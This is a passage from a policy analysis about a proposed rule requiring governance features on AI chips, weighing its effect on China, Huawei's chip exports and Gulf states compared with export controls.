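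A use rule would probably put less pressure on China than export controls do, because it wouldn't deny Chinese companies any chips. It would exclude Huawei from foreign data centers only until Huawei added the features and passed the tests. But China is already building a separate supply chain, and it bans foreign chips in state-funded data centers. Its large technology companies are turning to custom chips instead of general-purpose GPUs like Nvidia's, as Cao (2026) reports in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry*. TrendForce, a market research firm, describes a shift from foreign GPUs to a mix of domestic GPUs and companies' own designs. That shift makes outside supervision harder, because each company that designs its own accelerator gives laboratories another chip to test.

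The rule could speed up other countries' separation from the approved chip supply. A Gulf state that wanted to avoid outside supervision might choose Huawei's chips because they lacked governance features, which would give Huawei an export market it doesn't have now. Huawei's small output would limit how many of those countries it could supply in the next year or two. Participating states could use that time to offer undecided countries enough approved chips, on good enough terms, that they would have little reason to wait for Huawei.
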